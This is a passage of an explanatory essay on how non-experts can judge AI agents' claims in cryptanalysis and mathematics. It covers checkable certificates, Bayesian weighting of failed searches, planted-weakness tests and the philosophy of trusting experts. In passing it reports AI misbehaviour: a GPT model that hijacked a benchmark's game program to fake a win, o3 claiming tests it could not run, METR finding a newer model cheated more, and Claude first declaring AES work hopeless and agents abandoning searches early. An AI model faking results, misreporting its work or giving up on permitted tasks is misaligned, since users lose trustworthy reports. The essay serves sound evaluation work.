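Other tests also show that AI reviewers are useful but unreliable. For *SnapJudge* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30 proofs for flaws. Human reviewers had faulted 17 of them and called 13 correct. For a random pair with one proof from each group, the model gave the faulted one the worse score 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In *QEDBENCH* (2026), which compares seven AI graders with experts on university-level proofs, Llama 4 Maverick had a false-pass rate of 74.8%. The AI graders also rejected valid solutions that left out steps the experts considered obvious.

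Newer models may review better. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that, according to human referees, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the ten problems in First Proof's third batch in October 2026. The same paper used a second AI to grade its own system's results, but explains that the grades only compare the final statements with the published answers. A user who hears that an AI has "graded" a proof should ask whether it examined the argument.

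It also matters who made the reviewer. OpenAI used ChatGPT to help verify its attempts at the first batch of problems, so the author and the reviewer came from the same company.

### Asking for something the user can run

An AI's opinion about a proof can be right. In August 2026 Daniel Simon published a quantum algorithm for the dihedral coset problem, which is connected with lattices. When Saarinen asked an AI to formalise the work, it could formalise the algorithm but not the proof, and at least two of the lemmas looked wrong. Three other researchers have since shown that the algorithm doesn't solve the problem. But a person who couldn't follow the lemmas would have had no way to tell whether the objection to them was correct.

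A user should ask the second AI for something they can test. Suppose an agent claims that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n, and reports that it tested every n from 0 to 39 without a failure. Those tests are genuine, and a second AI might well agree with the claim. If the user asks for a counterexample instead, the second AI can answer n = 40, which gives 1,681, or 41 × 41. The user can check this arithmetic without relying on either AI.

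*Can AI Refute Economic Theory?* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour for published proofs, in which a person decides what looks suspicious and the model does the algebra and searches for counterexamples. The reviewer's instructions in *SnapJudge* follow the same principle by allowing the model to call a flaw serious only if it supplies evidence that others can check.

AI review has also worked well on a narrow question where people could confirm each finding. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) translates the main statements of 50 papers into Lean. After people had reviewed the translations, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol looked for mistranslations and found mistakes in 11, all of which the human reviewers had missed. In seven other cases, they found that the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without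 which the theorem was false. People checked the findings by hand before making any corrections.

For cryptanalysis, the request depends on what the agent claims:

| The agent's claim | What to ask the second AI for | How the user can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Only one encrypted message decrypts to a given key | Two different ones that decrypt to the same key | Decrypt both with the scheme's own software |
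| The attack works on every key | A key on which it fails | Run the attack on that key |
| The work grows eightfold when the size doubles | A program that measures the work at several sizes | Run it on a separate machine |
| A formula gives the number of false keys | A small cipher for which the formula is wrong | Try every key and count |

The smaller the request, the easier it is for the user to tell whether the AI has met it. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) found in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* that specialised prompts raised smaller models' accuracy on competition proofs by up to 9.1%, enough for some to match leading models. If the second AI reports that it searched for a counterexample and found none, the user again has only an AI's report of how thoroughly it searched.

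## What does it mean when the agent finds no weakness?

An agent may report no weakness because it searched a sound design thoroughly, because it missed a flaw, or because it barely searched. The report can read the same in each case, and it gives the user nothing to check by multiplying numbers, decrypting a message or running code. For example, Anthropic said in November that it had found no better non-quantum attack on any mainstream lattice system. This is the result of a search, but readers can easily take it to mean that the systems have no weakness.

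### Negative claims that have certificates

Some claims that something doesn't exist are easy to check. For example, "61 is prime" means that no number from 2 to 60 divides 61, and the short certificate described earlier proves this without trying any of those numbers.

The claim that 1,001 has no factor between 14 and 76 also has a certificate, the full factorisation 7 × 11 × 13. Any factor of 1,001 must be a product of some of these primes, so the only factors are 1, 7, 11, 13, 77, 91, 143 and 1,001, and none is between 14 and 76. The same method works for a 260-digit number if someone supplies its factors and proves that they are prime.

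In both examples, one fact about the number settles the question for every possible divisor. Nobody knows a fact about any practical cipher that does this for every possible attack, because an attack can be any program.

Cryptographers can prove narrower claims. Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, who designed AES, showed that any differential characteristic over four rounds involves at least 25 S-boxes. Each S-box lets the predicted difference through with probability at most 2^-6, so by the usual calculation the whole prediction holds with probability at most 2^-150. This rules out the simplest differential attacks on the full cipher, but not meet-in-the-middle attacks, the type that Claude improved.

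### Why a general proof would settle P versus NP

Polynomial time describes how work grows with input size, so the argument requires a family of ciphers, one for each key length, that all encrypt quickly. Suppose an attacker has enough known plaintext to single out the key. The question "Does a matching key begin with 01?" is in NP, because anyone given the key can quickly check a "yes" by encrypting the known plaintext.

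If P equals NP, some program answers every such question in polynomial time, and the attacker can find the key one binary digit at a time. For the key 0110, the questions would be:

- Does a matching key begin with 0? Yes.
- With 00? No, so it begins with 01.
- With 010? No, so it begins with 011.
- Is it 0110? Yes.

Finding a 128-bit key would take 128 questions instead of up to 2^128 trials. So if P equals NP, an attacker can break every family of this kind in polynomial time. A proof that some family resists all polynomial-time attacks would therefore also be a proof that P and NP differ.

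A proof that P and NP differ would show that some problems in NP have hard cases. That wouldn't be enough to prove a cipher secure, because a cipher has to be hard to break for nearly every key.

The argument doesn't apply to the one-time pad, because it uses a new random key as long as the message. Every possible message of that length matches the ciphertext under some key, so extra computing power doesn't help the attacker. Few people can use the pad, because sharing that much key secretly is as hard as sharing the message.

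### "Just genuinely hard"

Anthropic reports that Claude at first would not work on attacking AES, claiming that nobody could improve on the existing attacks. One early run ended with a message that five and six rounds were "just genuinely hard". In another message, Claude explained that it had found nothing "because there's nothing easy to find".

The researcher replied that models tend to treat the problem as impossible and so don't try. Claude then rewrote its agents' instructions to demand new ideas, and the agents produced some for six rounds. The researcher asked why Claude wasn't attacking seven. Over the next three days, the researcher sent only three more substantive prompts, telling Claude to stop looking for simple attacks, not to switch to another cipher, and to aim for findings that were hard to reach. This work produced the improved attack on seven rounds.

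None of these prompts contained a cryptographic idea, although the choice of seven rounds gave Claude a better target. Someone with no mathematical training could have written the other prompts.

Claude's early messages may have been accurate, since the attack was not easy to find, but they were poor evidence about what a longer search would find. The episode doesn't show that AES is weak, because the new attack is impractical and doesn't cover three of the cipher's rounds. It also doesn't show how often encouragement works, because Anthropic doesn't report how many encouraged runs found nothing and describes no comparison run in which Claude had more time without encouragement.

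Agents give up early on other problems too. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes an attempt to improve a sorting network, a fixed list of comparisons that puts any 31 items in order. The best known list has 180 comparisons, and mathematicians have proved only that at least 141 are necessary. Six agent runs tried and failed to find one with 179. The closest attempt sorted every pattern of 0s and 1s except one. Two of the runs judged further search hopeless and returned the list they had started with, so a report of six failed searches would have overcounted by two.

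In pilot runs for *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents often settled on an approach before exploring enough. The researchers then set a minimum exploration time, but the agents still committed to unpromising approaches too quickly.

Some researchers tell agents that success is possible so that they don't give up. *When Algorithmic Exploration Becomes Cheap* (2026) reports telling agents that "The final goal is achievable", to keep them from explaining why the task was difficult instead of continuing to work on it. Fluri and colleagues told every agent that an efficient break existed, although for most of the schemes in *CryptanalysisBench* nobody knew whether this was true.

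The drawback is that an agent working under such instructions can't give a useful opinion on whether the scheme is secure. It may also try to win without breaking the scheme. In an early version of the benchmark, a GPT model took over the program that ran the games and faked a victory, which the verifier accepted.

### Testing the searcher on broken schemes

A negative result deserves more weight if the same agent, with the same time and tools, usually finds flaws that are known to exist. Fluri and colleagues measured this detection rate on 49 schemes with known practical attacks. Each model had two two-hour attempts at each scheme, and a scheme counted as broken if either attempt succeeded. GLM-5.2 broke 32 of the schemes (65%), Claude Opus 4.8 broke 36, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each broke 37, and Claude Mythos 5 broke 42 (86%).

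No model broke SIKE, WalnutDSA or Compact-LWE in those runs. SIKE had reached the fourth round of a NIST competition before researchers found an attack that, according to Anthropic, took an hour on a laptop. Five models made a total of ten attempts on SIKE, and all of them failed even though the scheme is thoroughly broken.

Given sixteen hours per scheme, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49, including SIKE after 8.9 hours and WalnutDSA after 3.5. It spent most of the extra time programming attacks, not discovering them. In the rest of the benchmark, it broke 57 versions of schemes in sixteen hours that it had failed to break in two, and in about 49 of these cases the two-hour run had already located the weakness. It also failed to break 12 versions in sixteen hours that it had broken in two, which Fluri and colleagues attribute to chance.

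When an agent reports no weakness, the user should ask for a list of every weakness it suspected, including those it couldn't turn into a working attack.

### How much a failed search lowers the risk

Suppose one in ten schemes of some type has a practical attack, and an agent finds 42 out of every 49 such attacks. Among 4,900 schemes, 490 are breakable, and the agent breaks 420 of them and misses 70. It also finds nothing in the 4,410 sound schemes, so 70 of its 4,480 negative reports, or 1.6%, are about breakable schemes.

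If the agent finds only 10% of flaws, it misses 441 of the 490 breakable schemes. Those 441 make up 9.1% of its 4,851 negative reports, barely below the original 10%.

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. If p is the probability of a practical attack before the search and d is the detection rate, then the probability after a failed search is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p).

| Detection rate | Risk falls from 10% to | From 50% to | From 90% to |
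|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.1% | 47% | 89% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33% | 82% |
| 42 of 49 | 1.6% | 12.5% | 56% |
| 47 of 49 | 0.5% | 3.9% | 27% |

The last column might suit an amateur's cipher. Such a cipher is more likely than not to be breakable, even after an agent that finds 42 of 49 flaws has searched it and found none.

The starting figure is a judgement, but past schemes offer some guidance. Of the 183 NIST competition entries in the benchmark, 47 had practical attacks fast enough to serve as tests. A starting risk of about one in four is therefore reasonable for a new entry that nobody has examined, but much too high for AES.

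### Known flaws and unknown flaws

The rate of 42 in 49 may be too optimistic for flaws that nobody has published, partly because the models may remember the published attacks. The Claude models recognised the old cipher FEAL-4 immediately, and Mythos 5 named a useful differential before it had written any code. But memory isn't the whole explanation, since GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 broke FEAL-4 with a general equation solver and didn't mention the known attack.

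AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, provides a partial test. An efficient attack on it was published in May 2026, after the reported end of the training data for the six models that Fluri and colleagues tried. The attacker sees the same secret used with several public values, and the attack is harder with fewer values. The published attack takes about an hour with 15 values. None of the models succeeded with 15 or rediscovered the published method, but two succeeded with 25 using a simpler method.

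Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both failed when the number of values was unlimited. They could have succeeded using only 25 of them, so they must have missed a weakness that was there.

The published flaws may also have been easier to find. Nearly all the NIST entries among the 49 schemes had dropped out by the second round. All five models broke the same 24 schemes, whose weaknesses were apparent from the source code. A flaw that experts have missed through years of review is probably harder to spot.

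Mythos 5's longer runs give a rough idea of the difference. Among full-strength schemes with no known attack fast enough to serve as a test, it broke 12 when given two hours and nine more when given sixteen hours. The two-hour runs found at most 12 of these 21 flaws, or 57%, compared with 86% of the known ones. The true rate is lower if the longer runs also missed flaws. Most of the 21 flaws were mistakes in the code. At a 57% detection rate, a failed search lowers a 10% risk of a flaw only to 4.5%.

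Liu and colleagues point out that the best human analysts concentrated on a few standards such as AES and SHA-3 and left scores of other designs under-analysed. Those designs may still have easy flaws, like the one in SpoC that took only two requests to exploit. Before an agent examines it, an obscure scheme is more likely than AES to be flawed, but the agent is also more likely to find any flaw it has.

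### Hundreds of failed attempts

Repeating a search helps less if every run misses the same kinds of flaw. Suppose a scheme has a 10% risk of a flaw, and each run has a 25% chance of finding the flaw if there is one. If the runs are independent, ten runs that find nothing lower the risk to 0.6%. Now suppose half of all flaws are of a kind the agent never finds, and each run has a 50% chance of finding any other flaw. A single run still has a 25% chance of finding a flaw if there is one, but ten runs that find nothing leave a risk of 5.3%, and ten thousand would barely lower it further.

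This matters for agents that look for a faster way to factor. In *Polynomial Time Factoring Algorithm*, the programmer geohot (2026) predicts that AI is only a few models away from a short program that factors in polynomial time. In his public repository, *geohot/factoring*, he tells agents that the year is really 2035, that the problem has a solution, and that their job is to reconstruct it. The repository has no published release.

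Even a log of several hundred failed approaches would be weak evidence that no fast factoring algorithm exists, because agents that learned from the same literature could all overlook the same idea. Nobody can measure how often such a search would find a fast algorithm if one existed, since there is no known example to test it with. Geohot notes that nobody proved computers could recognise primes in polynomial time until 2002, long after people had begun looking for fast tests.

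### Planting weaknesses

A company that has designed its own scheme can measure an agent's detection rate by hiding new flaws in copies of it. The agent can't remember attacks on these flaws, because nobody has published any. A non-expert can commission the test:

1. Ask a cryptographer who has no part in the search to prepare ten copies with one hidden weakness each, and several unaltered copies.
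2. Get a program that exploits each weakness, and keep it from the agent. Run it on fresh keys. It should break the weakened copy and fail on the original.
3. Give the agent each copy in a separate session, under a neutral name, with the same instructions, tools and time as in the real search.
4. Run the agent's attacks on fresh keys, and count how many of the weakened copies it broke.

If the agent breaks all ten altered copies, its detection rate for weaknesses of this kind is at least 74%, with 95% confidence. If the real scheme was thought to have a 10% chance of such a weakness, a failed search then lowers that chance to 2.8% or less. If the agent breaks none, its detection rate is at most 26%, with the same confidence, and its failure to break the real scheme is little evidence that the scheme is secure. Any claim to have broken an unaltered copy needs checking, since the agent may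 have found a real flaw.

The result depends on which weaknesses the cryptographer plants. Some should be omissions, such as a missing check, because in Litvak's test every planted error that all the AI reviewers missed was a deletion. Having an AI plant the weaknesses would be cheaper, but it may leave clumsy mistakes that make the searcher look better than it is. For example, when Claude Opus 4.8 shrank one scheme for the benchmark, it reduced one parameter but didn't shrink a block of memory whose size depended on it.

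Planting a weakness works less well for a famous cipher, because the agent may know the original and notice the change. Testers can instead use versions of the cipher with fewer rounds. Published methods break five-round AES easily, so if an agent can't do the same, its failure to break all ten rounds is practically no evidence that AES is secure.

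## When is it reasonable to rely on work one cannot assess?

People rely on work they can't assess when they take a medicine or drive over a bridge. In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because of its carburettor. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them.

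Hardwig argues that it can be rational to believe a result one cannot assess. If A has good reasons to believe something, and B has good reasons to think that A has them, then B may believe it too. B's reasons are about A, for instance that A has spent years studying the question. B can raise objections but lacks the training to judge whether they are any good, so A has to judge them.

As an exception, Hardwig allows a layperson to refuse to defer if there is evidence that the expert is biased, lying or covering up a mistake. Such evidence matters more to a layperson than to the expert's colleagues, who can test the arguments themselves.

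Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics experiment with 99 authors, who looked through more than two million photographs to find 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of them didn't know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper, and none could have done the whole experiment alone. But for each part of the work, somebody had the evidence. Hardwig insists that a chain of people relying on one another must end with someone who does.

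If nobody has checked an agent's mathematics, anyone who trusts the result is relying on the agent alone. With the attack on seven-round AES, people could rely on two researchers who had spent nearly a month testing the claim. Someone who gets a similar report from an agent at home has no such people to rely on. They need evidence that the report's argument is sound, and they can't get it by reading the argument.

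In a second paper (1991), Hardwig added that this kind of knowledge depends on the expert's character as well as their ability. The expert has to be truthful and careful, and has to know the limits of their own competence. In *Believing on Trust* (2014), Kappel proposed an account of how this kind of trust could support knowledge.

### Judging an expert from outside

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, thinks a layperson's trust in an expert needn't be blind, although Hardwig called it that. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments by third parties, the experts' interests, and their track records. All five are available for AI agents, but some are much weaker evidence than they would be for people.

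A novice who can't follow a debate between two experts can still notice that one answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. He is warier of quick, smooth replies, because a well-coached witness can give them without knowing much. A language model can reply fluently to almost any objection, so its fluency is nearly useless as evidence, and even an unbroken series of replies proves little. A reply the novice can test, such as a pair of messages that should decrypt to the same key, is more useful.

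Agreement among experts counts only if they don't all follow the same source. Goldman shows this with Bayes' rule. Let H be the claim that an attack works, and let X and Y stand for its acceptance by two reviewers. Learning that the first reviewer accepts H multiplies the odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not H).

Learning that the second also accepts it multiplies the odds again, by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H).

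If the second reviewer accepts 80% of the claims the first accepts, whether true or false, its agreement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.8/0.8 = 1. The agreement therefore adds no evidence, even though the reviewers sometimes disagree. If the second reviewer instead accepts 80% of the true claims that the first accepts but only 40% of the false ones, its agreement doubles the odds.

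Goldman thinks a novice can often expect scientists to be at least partly independent, because they criticise one another's work. There is less reason to expect this of leading AI models, which often make the same errors. A second model's agreement is stronger evidence if it reaches the result in a different way, for example by running an experiment that the first did not.

Third-party assessments include degrees and professional licences. The nearest equivalents for an agent are benchmark scores and outside evaluations, but these apply to a particular model with a given set of tools and amount of time. Claude Mythos 5, for example, broke more of the schemes in *CryptanalysisBench* when it had more time. Goldman also suggests that if an expert has proved reliable, people can reasonably expect the same of the expert's trainees. Reasoning this way from one version of a model to the next would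 be risky, because a newer model may be more capable and still cheat more, as METR found when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol.

As evidence that interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of cancer drug studies. Unfavourable conclusions appeared in 38% of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations and 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies might have chosen to study more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole difference, but readers have good reason to be cautious. The same caution applies when an AI company announces a discovery by its own model. An agent has no salary or shares, but its training may have rewarded it for appearing to succeed, and its operator may have told it that a break exists.

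Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. His example is a prediction of a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. A novice can't assess the prediction now, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to. If someone's predictions of this kind repeatedly come true, a novice can conclude, without learning any astronomy, that the person knows something.

Not everyone thinks novices can use such evidence well. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices shouldn't try to settle an expert dispute by studying the issue themselves, but also objects to Goldman's alternative. Goldman himself acknowledges its limits, noting that a juror can't look up how often each expert witness has been right.

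### Believing a theorem because a computer said so

In lectures in 1970, the philosopher Saul Kripke discussed someone who believes that a number is prime because of a computer's output. Someone who did the calculation could know this a priori, meaning by reasoning alone. Kripke argued that the person who relies on the machine believes it partly because of what they know about physics and the machine's construction, so their belief is a posteriori, or dependent on experience.

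Kripke's account fits an ordinary program better than an AI agent. An engineer can explain why a processor multiplies correctly and why a primality test gives the right answer. Nobody can yet explain in a similar way why a language model's statement that a number is prime should be true. The user can therefore rely on the program for the reasons Kripke gave if the agent runs PARI/GP and the user repeats the run, but those reasons don't apply if the agent merely reports that the number is prime.

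Six years after the lectures, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove the four-colour theorem, that four colours are enough for any flat map if regions that share a border must have different colours. They showed that any smallest counterexample must contain at least one of 1,936 arrangements of regions. Their program then checked that none of these could occur in a smallest counterexample. No person could check all the cases by hand.

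The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that accepting this as a proof changes what "proof" means. According to the lecture slides *Computers, mathematical proof, and the nature of the human mind*, he concluded that mathematicians could know the theorem only a posteriori, because their knowledge depended on the reliability of the computer and the program.

Tymoczko also imagined a community of Martian mathematicians with a genius named Simon. At first Simon publishes proofs the others can follow. Later he writes that a proof is too long to include but that he has verified it. The others trust him so much that they add these results to their mathematics, with "Simon says" as the justification. Tymoczko thought this was no longer mathematics. In his view, an appeal to a computer has the same form, but people have independent evidence that computers are reliable.

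Current AI agents are closer to Simon than to Appel and Haken's computer. Others have confirmed some of the agents' proofs and answers, and this success makes people more willing to accept results that nobody has confirmed. As with Simon, people have only the agent's record to go on, not an explanation of how it works that would justify accepting those results.

A proof that people can read isn't always safer than one they can't. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem that had the same structure as Appel and Haken's but needed only six arrangements. It was short enough for any mathematician to follow, but according to Quanta Magazine (2026), 11 years passed before Percy Heawood found the flaw. Appel and Haken's result has held up, and in 2005 Georges Gonthier confirmed it with a proof that a computer checked step by step.

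Swart (1980) answered criticism like Tymoczko's by arguing that it is reasonable to regard all mathematical truths as a priori, however people arrive at them. He also proposed a new category between conjecture and theorem. A similar category would be useful for agents' results that have passed some tests but that no one has read.

Tyler Burge defended reliance on computer proofs by arguing that people are entitled to accept what they are told if they understand it and have no stronger reason to doubt it. They don't first need evidence that the speaker is reliable. Begby's review of Burge's essays, *Cognition through Understanding*, quotes his example of Pythagoras' theorem, which most people accepted from others before they knew a proof. Burge originally held that knowledge gained in this way could be entirely a priori, and that this could extend to results from a computer. According to the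 Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, he later called the a priori claim a large mistake, because the listener still has to hear or read the words. But he still held that people may accept what they are told unless they have reason not to.

Burge's defence of this principle starts from the idea that intelligible language is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources generally present the truth. A language model produces intelligible text whether or not it has done the work it describes, so this is a poor starting point for an agent's report. Even if the principle applies to AI, there are now strong reasons for doubt. In Goldman's example, a driver resting with closed eyes hears someone describe the passing cars. The driver can reasonably believe the descriptions until they look up and see that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The o3 model was in much the same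 position as the speaker when it claimed to have tested a number with software it couldn't run.

### Tests that depend on chance

The Miller–Rabin test gives only a probability that a number is prime. In 1997 the philosopher Don Fallis argued that mathematicians who want to know what is true have no good reason to reject this kind of evidence. The probability of error can be made far smaller than the chance of a mistake in a long ordinary proof.

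Kenny Easwaran replied in 2009 that ordinary proofs have another advantage, which he called transferability. An expert can check the steps of an ordinary proof on the page and become convinced without trusting whoever wrote it. A report of a probabilistic test isn't transferable, because the reader has to trust that the author chose the test values at random and didn't leave out any failures.

The composite number 2047 passes the Miller–Rabin test for 240 of the 2,044 possible bases. An agent that drew bases at random would need about 85 draws to find ten bases for which 2047 passes. If it reported only those ten, every pass would be genuine and anyone could repeat it. But a reader who thought the agent had drawn only those ten would conclude that a composite had less than one chance in a million of passing all ten.

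Readers who draw their own bases for a probabilistic test get good evidence without trusting someone else's choice, though anyone they tell about it has to trust them in turn. The advantage Easwaran sees in ordinary proofs is that readers can check the steps themselves. Someone who can't follow proofs doesn't get that advantage, so they are better off with a probabilistic test they can run.

### Reliability without transparency

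Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) argued that people can be justified in trusting a computer simulation whose steps they cannot follow, if the process is reliable. They named four sources of evidence for reliability: tests of the program against known solutions and real measurements, tests of whether small changes in the assumptions alter the results, a history of successes and failures, and the judgement of experts.

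Hardly anyone who uses weather forecasts could follow the calculations behind them, but millions of people see every day whether the forecasts were right. Similarly, Anthropic's researchers can test their attack on LEA on new keys without fully understanding it.

This approach faces what philosophers call the generality problem. The same piece of work belongs to many types of process, and these may differ in reliability. Mythos 5, for instance, found a much larger share of the published flaws in *CryptanalysisBench* than of the unpublished ones. To judge how reliable the model is on a new scheme, a user has to decide which group the scheme most resembles, and that may take expertise the user doesn't have.

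The approach also assumes that someone can find out the right answer in enough cases to measure reliability, but nobody will ever know whether some of an agent's claims are correct.

### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

If an agent has been right whenever people could check it, it is sometimes reasonable to infer that it is probably right when they can't. Suppose an agent compares 1,000 programs with their specifications and reports which ones contain errors. Checking each verdict would take a specialist a day. If the user picks 50 verdicts at random after the agent has delivered them all, and a specialist finds that all 50 are right, the user can be 95% confident that at least about 94% of the whole set are right. The specialist could have checked any of the others, so there is no reason to think that the unchecked verdicts are worse.

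An agent's success on claims that have been checked is much weaker evidence for unchecked claims of a different kind. Anyone can eventually see whether a recovered key is correct, just as anyone can see whether the eclipse in Goldman's example occurs as predicted. Nobody can do this for a claim about an attack that will never be run. Later events can disprove a report that there is no weakness, but they can't confirm it. Novices therefore can't establish the agent's track record on either kind of claim as they can for recovered keys.

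A record of correct keys also does not show how often the agent's reasoning is right. An agent can usually test a key or a factorisation before reporting it, and try again if it fails. If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, an agent that makes 44 attempts will find at least one correct answer 99% of the time, and if it reports only answers that pass the test, it will never report a wrong one. When there is no test, the agent cannot tell which attempt to report. If it reports the first one, it will be right 10% of the time, but a user who had seen only its keys and factorisations would expect it to be right nearly every time.

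To avoid this trap, the user can ask for predictions instead of answers. Before the agent runs an attack on a small version of a cipher, it should predict how long the attack will take and how often it will succeed, so that the user can compare the prediction with the result. This tests the same ability the agent will need for an attack that nobody can run. When Nasr and Carlini timed the steps of the AES attack, they found that their count of operations had overstated the speed-up by a little over a factor of two. A longer series of such comparisons would show how much to discount the next count, but only if the errors don't grow with the size of the attack.

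Error rates may well rise on harder tasks, which leave more room for mistakes. AI reviewers, for example, catch a smaller share of the errors in research papers than in competition proofs, so a user who judged them by their good record on competition proofs would trust their reviews of research papers too much.

Selective reporting also makes an agent's record look better than it is. Suppose an agent drafts 1,000 attacks on paper, of which ten are sound, and a reviewer accepts every sound one but also 5% of the others. The reviewer will accept about 50 unsound attacks along with the ten sound ones, so only about one in six accepted attacks is sound. If half of the drafts had been sound, the same reviewer would have accepted 500 sound attacks and 25 unsound ones, so about 95% of those accepted would be sound. Someone reading a single accepted attack can't tell these situations apart without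 knowing how many drafts there were and how good they were on average. This is a good reason to want a list of the problems a model failed to solve, which Andrew Sutherland asked OpenAI to provide.

Training can also make an agent behave differently depending on whether a task's answer can be checked. Developers can reward the agent for being right when it can, but otherwise they may have to reward whatever a person or another model approves of, which can teach the agent to write convincing arguments instead of correct ones. If this happens, the agent's success at recovering keys is evidence only about the kind of task where it was rewarded for being right.

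In 2025 Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and two colleagues described a related problem with how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model that guesses at random on a question with four possible answers scores a quarter of a point more on average than one that admits ignorance. They proposed telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level t, and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the deduction is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. A guess with a 25% chance of being right would score 0.25 − 0.75 × 9 = −6.5 points on average.

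This would help most on questions with known answers, because otherwise nobody can decide whether to deduct the points.

Finally, an agent has no career to lose. The philosopher Richard Moran describes telling someone something as giving an assurance for which the speaker takes responsibility. A cryptographer who publishes an attack that doesn't work may lose colleagues' respect and future work. An AI company may also suffer if its published results are false, as OpenAI presumably knew when it took responsibility for its mathematical proofs. But an AI company has not taken responsibility in this way for an agent's report to a particular customer, and one false report among millions will hardly affect its reputation.

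### Do human experts deserve more trust?

Human experts have all these weaknesses too. They make more mistakes on harder problems, publish their successes and not their failures, and gain from appearing to be right. Some published attacks could never have worked, and reviewers didn't notice. If people still rely on cryptographers, it may seem unfair not to rely on an agent with a better record.

Comparing trust in an agent with trust in human cryptographers is fair if it includes everything that people rely on. People trust AES because many researchers have attacked it for more than twenty years, and any of them could have become famous by breaking it. Few would trust a cipher on one cryptographer's recommendation. Other experts quickly found the mistake in Yilei Chen's quantum algorithm. An agent's result can receive the same scrutiny if it is published. A private report about a company's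 own cipher can't, whether an agent or a human consultant wrote it, though the consultant has a reputation and perhaps a professional licence to protect.

People's abilities are also more predictable across tasks than an agent's. A cryptographer who can devise a new attack on AES can almost certainly explain a simple one, and colleagues have long experience of the mistakes such a person is likely to make. Mythos 5, by contrast, sometimes failed to break a scheme that it had broken in less time on an earlier attempt.

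But agents are much easier to test than human experts. Nobody could ask a professor to analyse fifty disguised ciphers before trusting the professor's opinion of one more, but an agent can do this in a few days, and the user can repeat the test whenever the model changes. The user can thus create a track record for the agent, whereas Goldman's juror can't look one up for an expert witness. Because humans also fail, it is reasonable to judge both by their results, but not to trust an agent without testing it. A human expert's results, though, usually come with a community that checks them.

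### How auditors rely on experts

Accountants have rules for this problem. An auditor who signs off a company's accounts may need to know the value of its buildings, oil reserves or pension promises without being able to calculate it. International Standard on Auditing 620 sets out what the auditor must do before using an expert's work. The auditor remains solely responsible for the audit opinion, even when relying on an expert.

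The auditor must first consider the expert's competence, capabilities and objectivity. Competence is the expert's level of skill, and capability is being able to use that skill in the circumstances, for example by having enough time. Objectivity is freedom from bias, conflicts of interest and pressure from others. The auditor must then learn enough about the field to define the work and judge whether it is adequate. The auditor must also agree the terms with the expert and evaluate the result.

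An AI agent wouldn't qualify as an expert under the standard, which defines one as an individual or organisation. But most of the steps can be adapted:

| What the auditor does | What someone using an agent can do | How well it carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Assesses competence | Test the agent on new tasks of the same kind | Well, if such tasks exist |
| Assesses capability | Check the time, tools and data that the agent had | Well |
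| Assesses objectivity | Find out who made the agent and what its instructions said | Partly, because training may have added biases that nobody can see |
| Learns enough about the field | Learn exactly what the claim covers, or hire a specialist | Poorly for most users |
| Agrees the scope of the work | Write instructions that require the agent to report failures | Partly, because the agent can ignore them without penalty |
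| Checks the source data | Get the key, code or cipher description from its owner | Very well |
| Evaluates assumptions and methods | Ask for small experiments that test each assumption | Partly |
| Compares the findings with other evidence | Compare the result with published attacks and small-scale runs | Fairly well |

The source data is the easiest part to check without expertise, and it is also worth checking when a human expert did the work. An attack on the wrong version of a cipher is useless even if the mathematics is perfect, just as a perfect valuation of the wrong building would be.

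The standard also requires more work when the matter is more important or the risk of error is greater. The same principle applies to an agent's claims, because the consequences of an error may vary greatly with what the agent reports. Suppose a company could replace a cipher with a sound one for $1 million, and an attack on the present cipher would cost it $100 million. Replacing it is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 1%. If an agent reports a weakness and the company gives the report only a 10% chance of being right, the expected loss is $10 million, so the company should replace the cipher or at least pay a specialist to review the report.

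Keeping the cipher requires much stronger evidence. In the previous section's example, a failed search lowered a 10% risk to 1.6%. The company's expected loss is then $1.6 million, still more than the replacement would cost. The company can therefore reasonably act on a report of a weakness that it only half believes, but it needs much more confidence in a report of security before it can safely rely on it.

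An auditor who finds an expert's work inadequate can't accept it just because the expert is well qualified. The auditor must ask for further work or look for other evidence. If neither is enough and the matter is important, the auditor has to qualify the opinion, which tells readers of the accounts what the auditor could not establish. Someone who passes on an agent's unchecked result can likewise state which parts they tested and which they accepted from the agent without testing.
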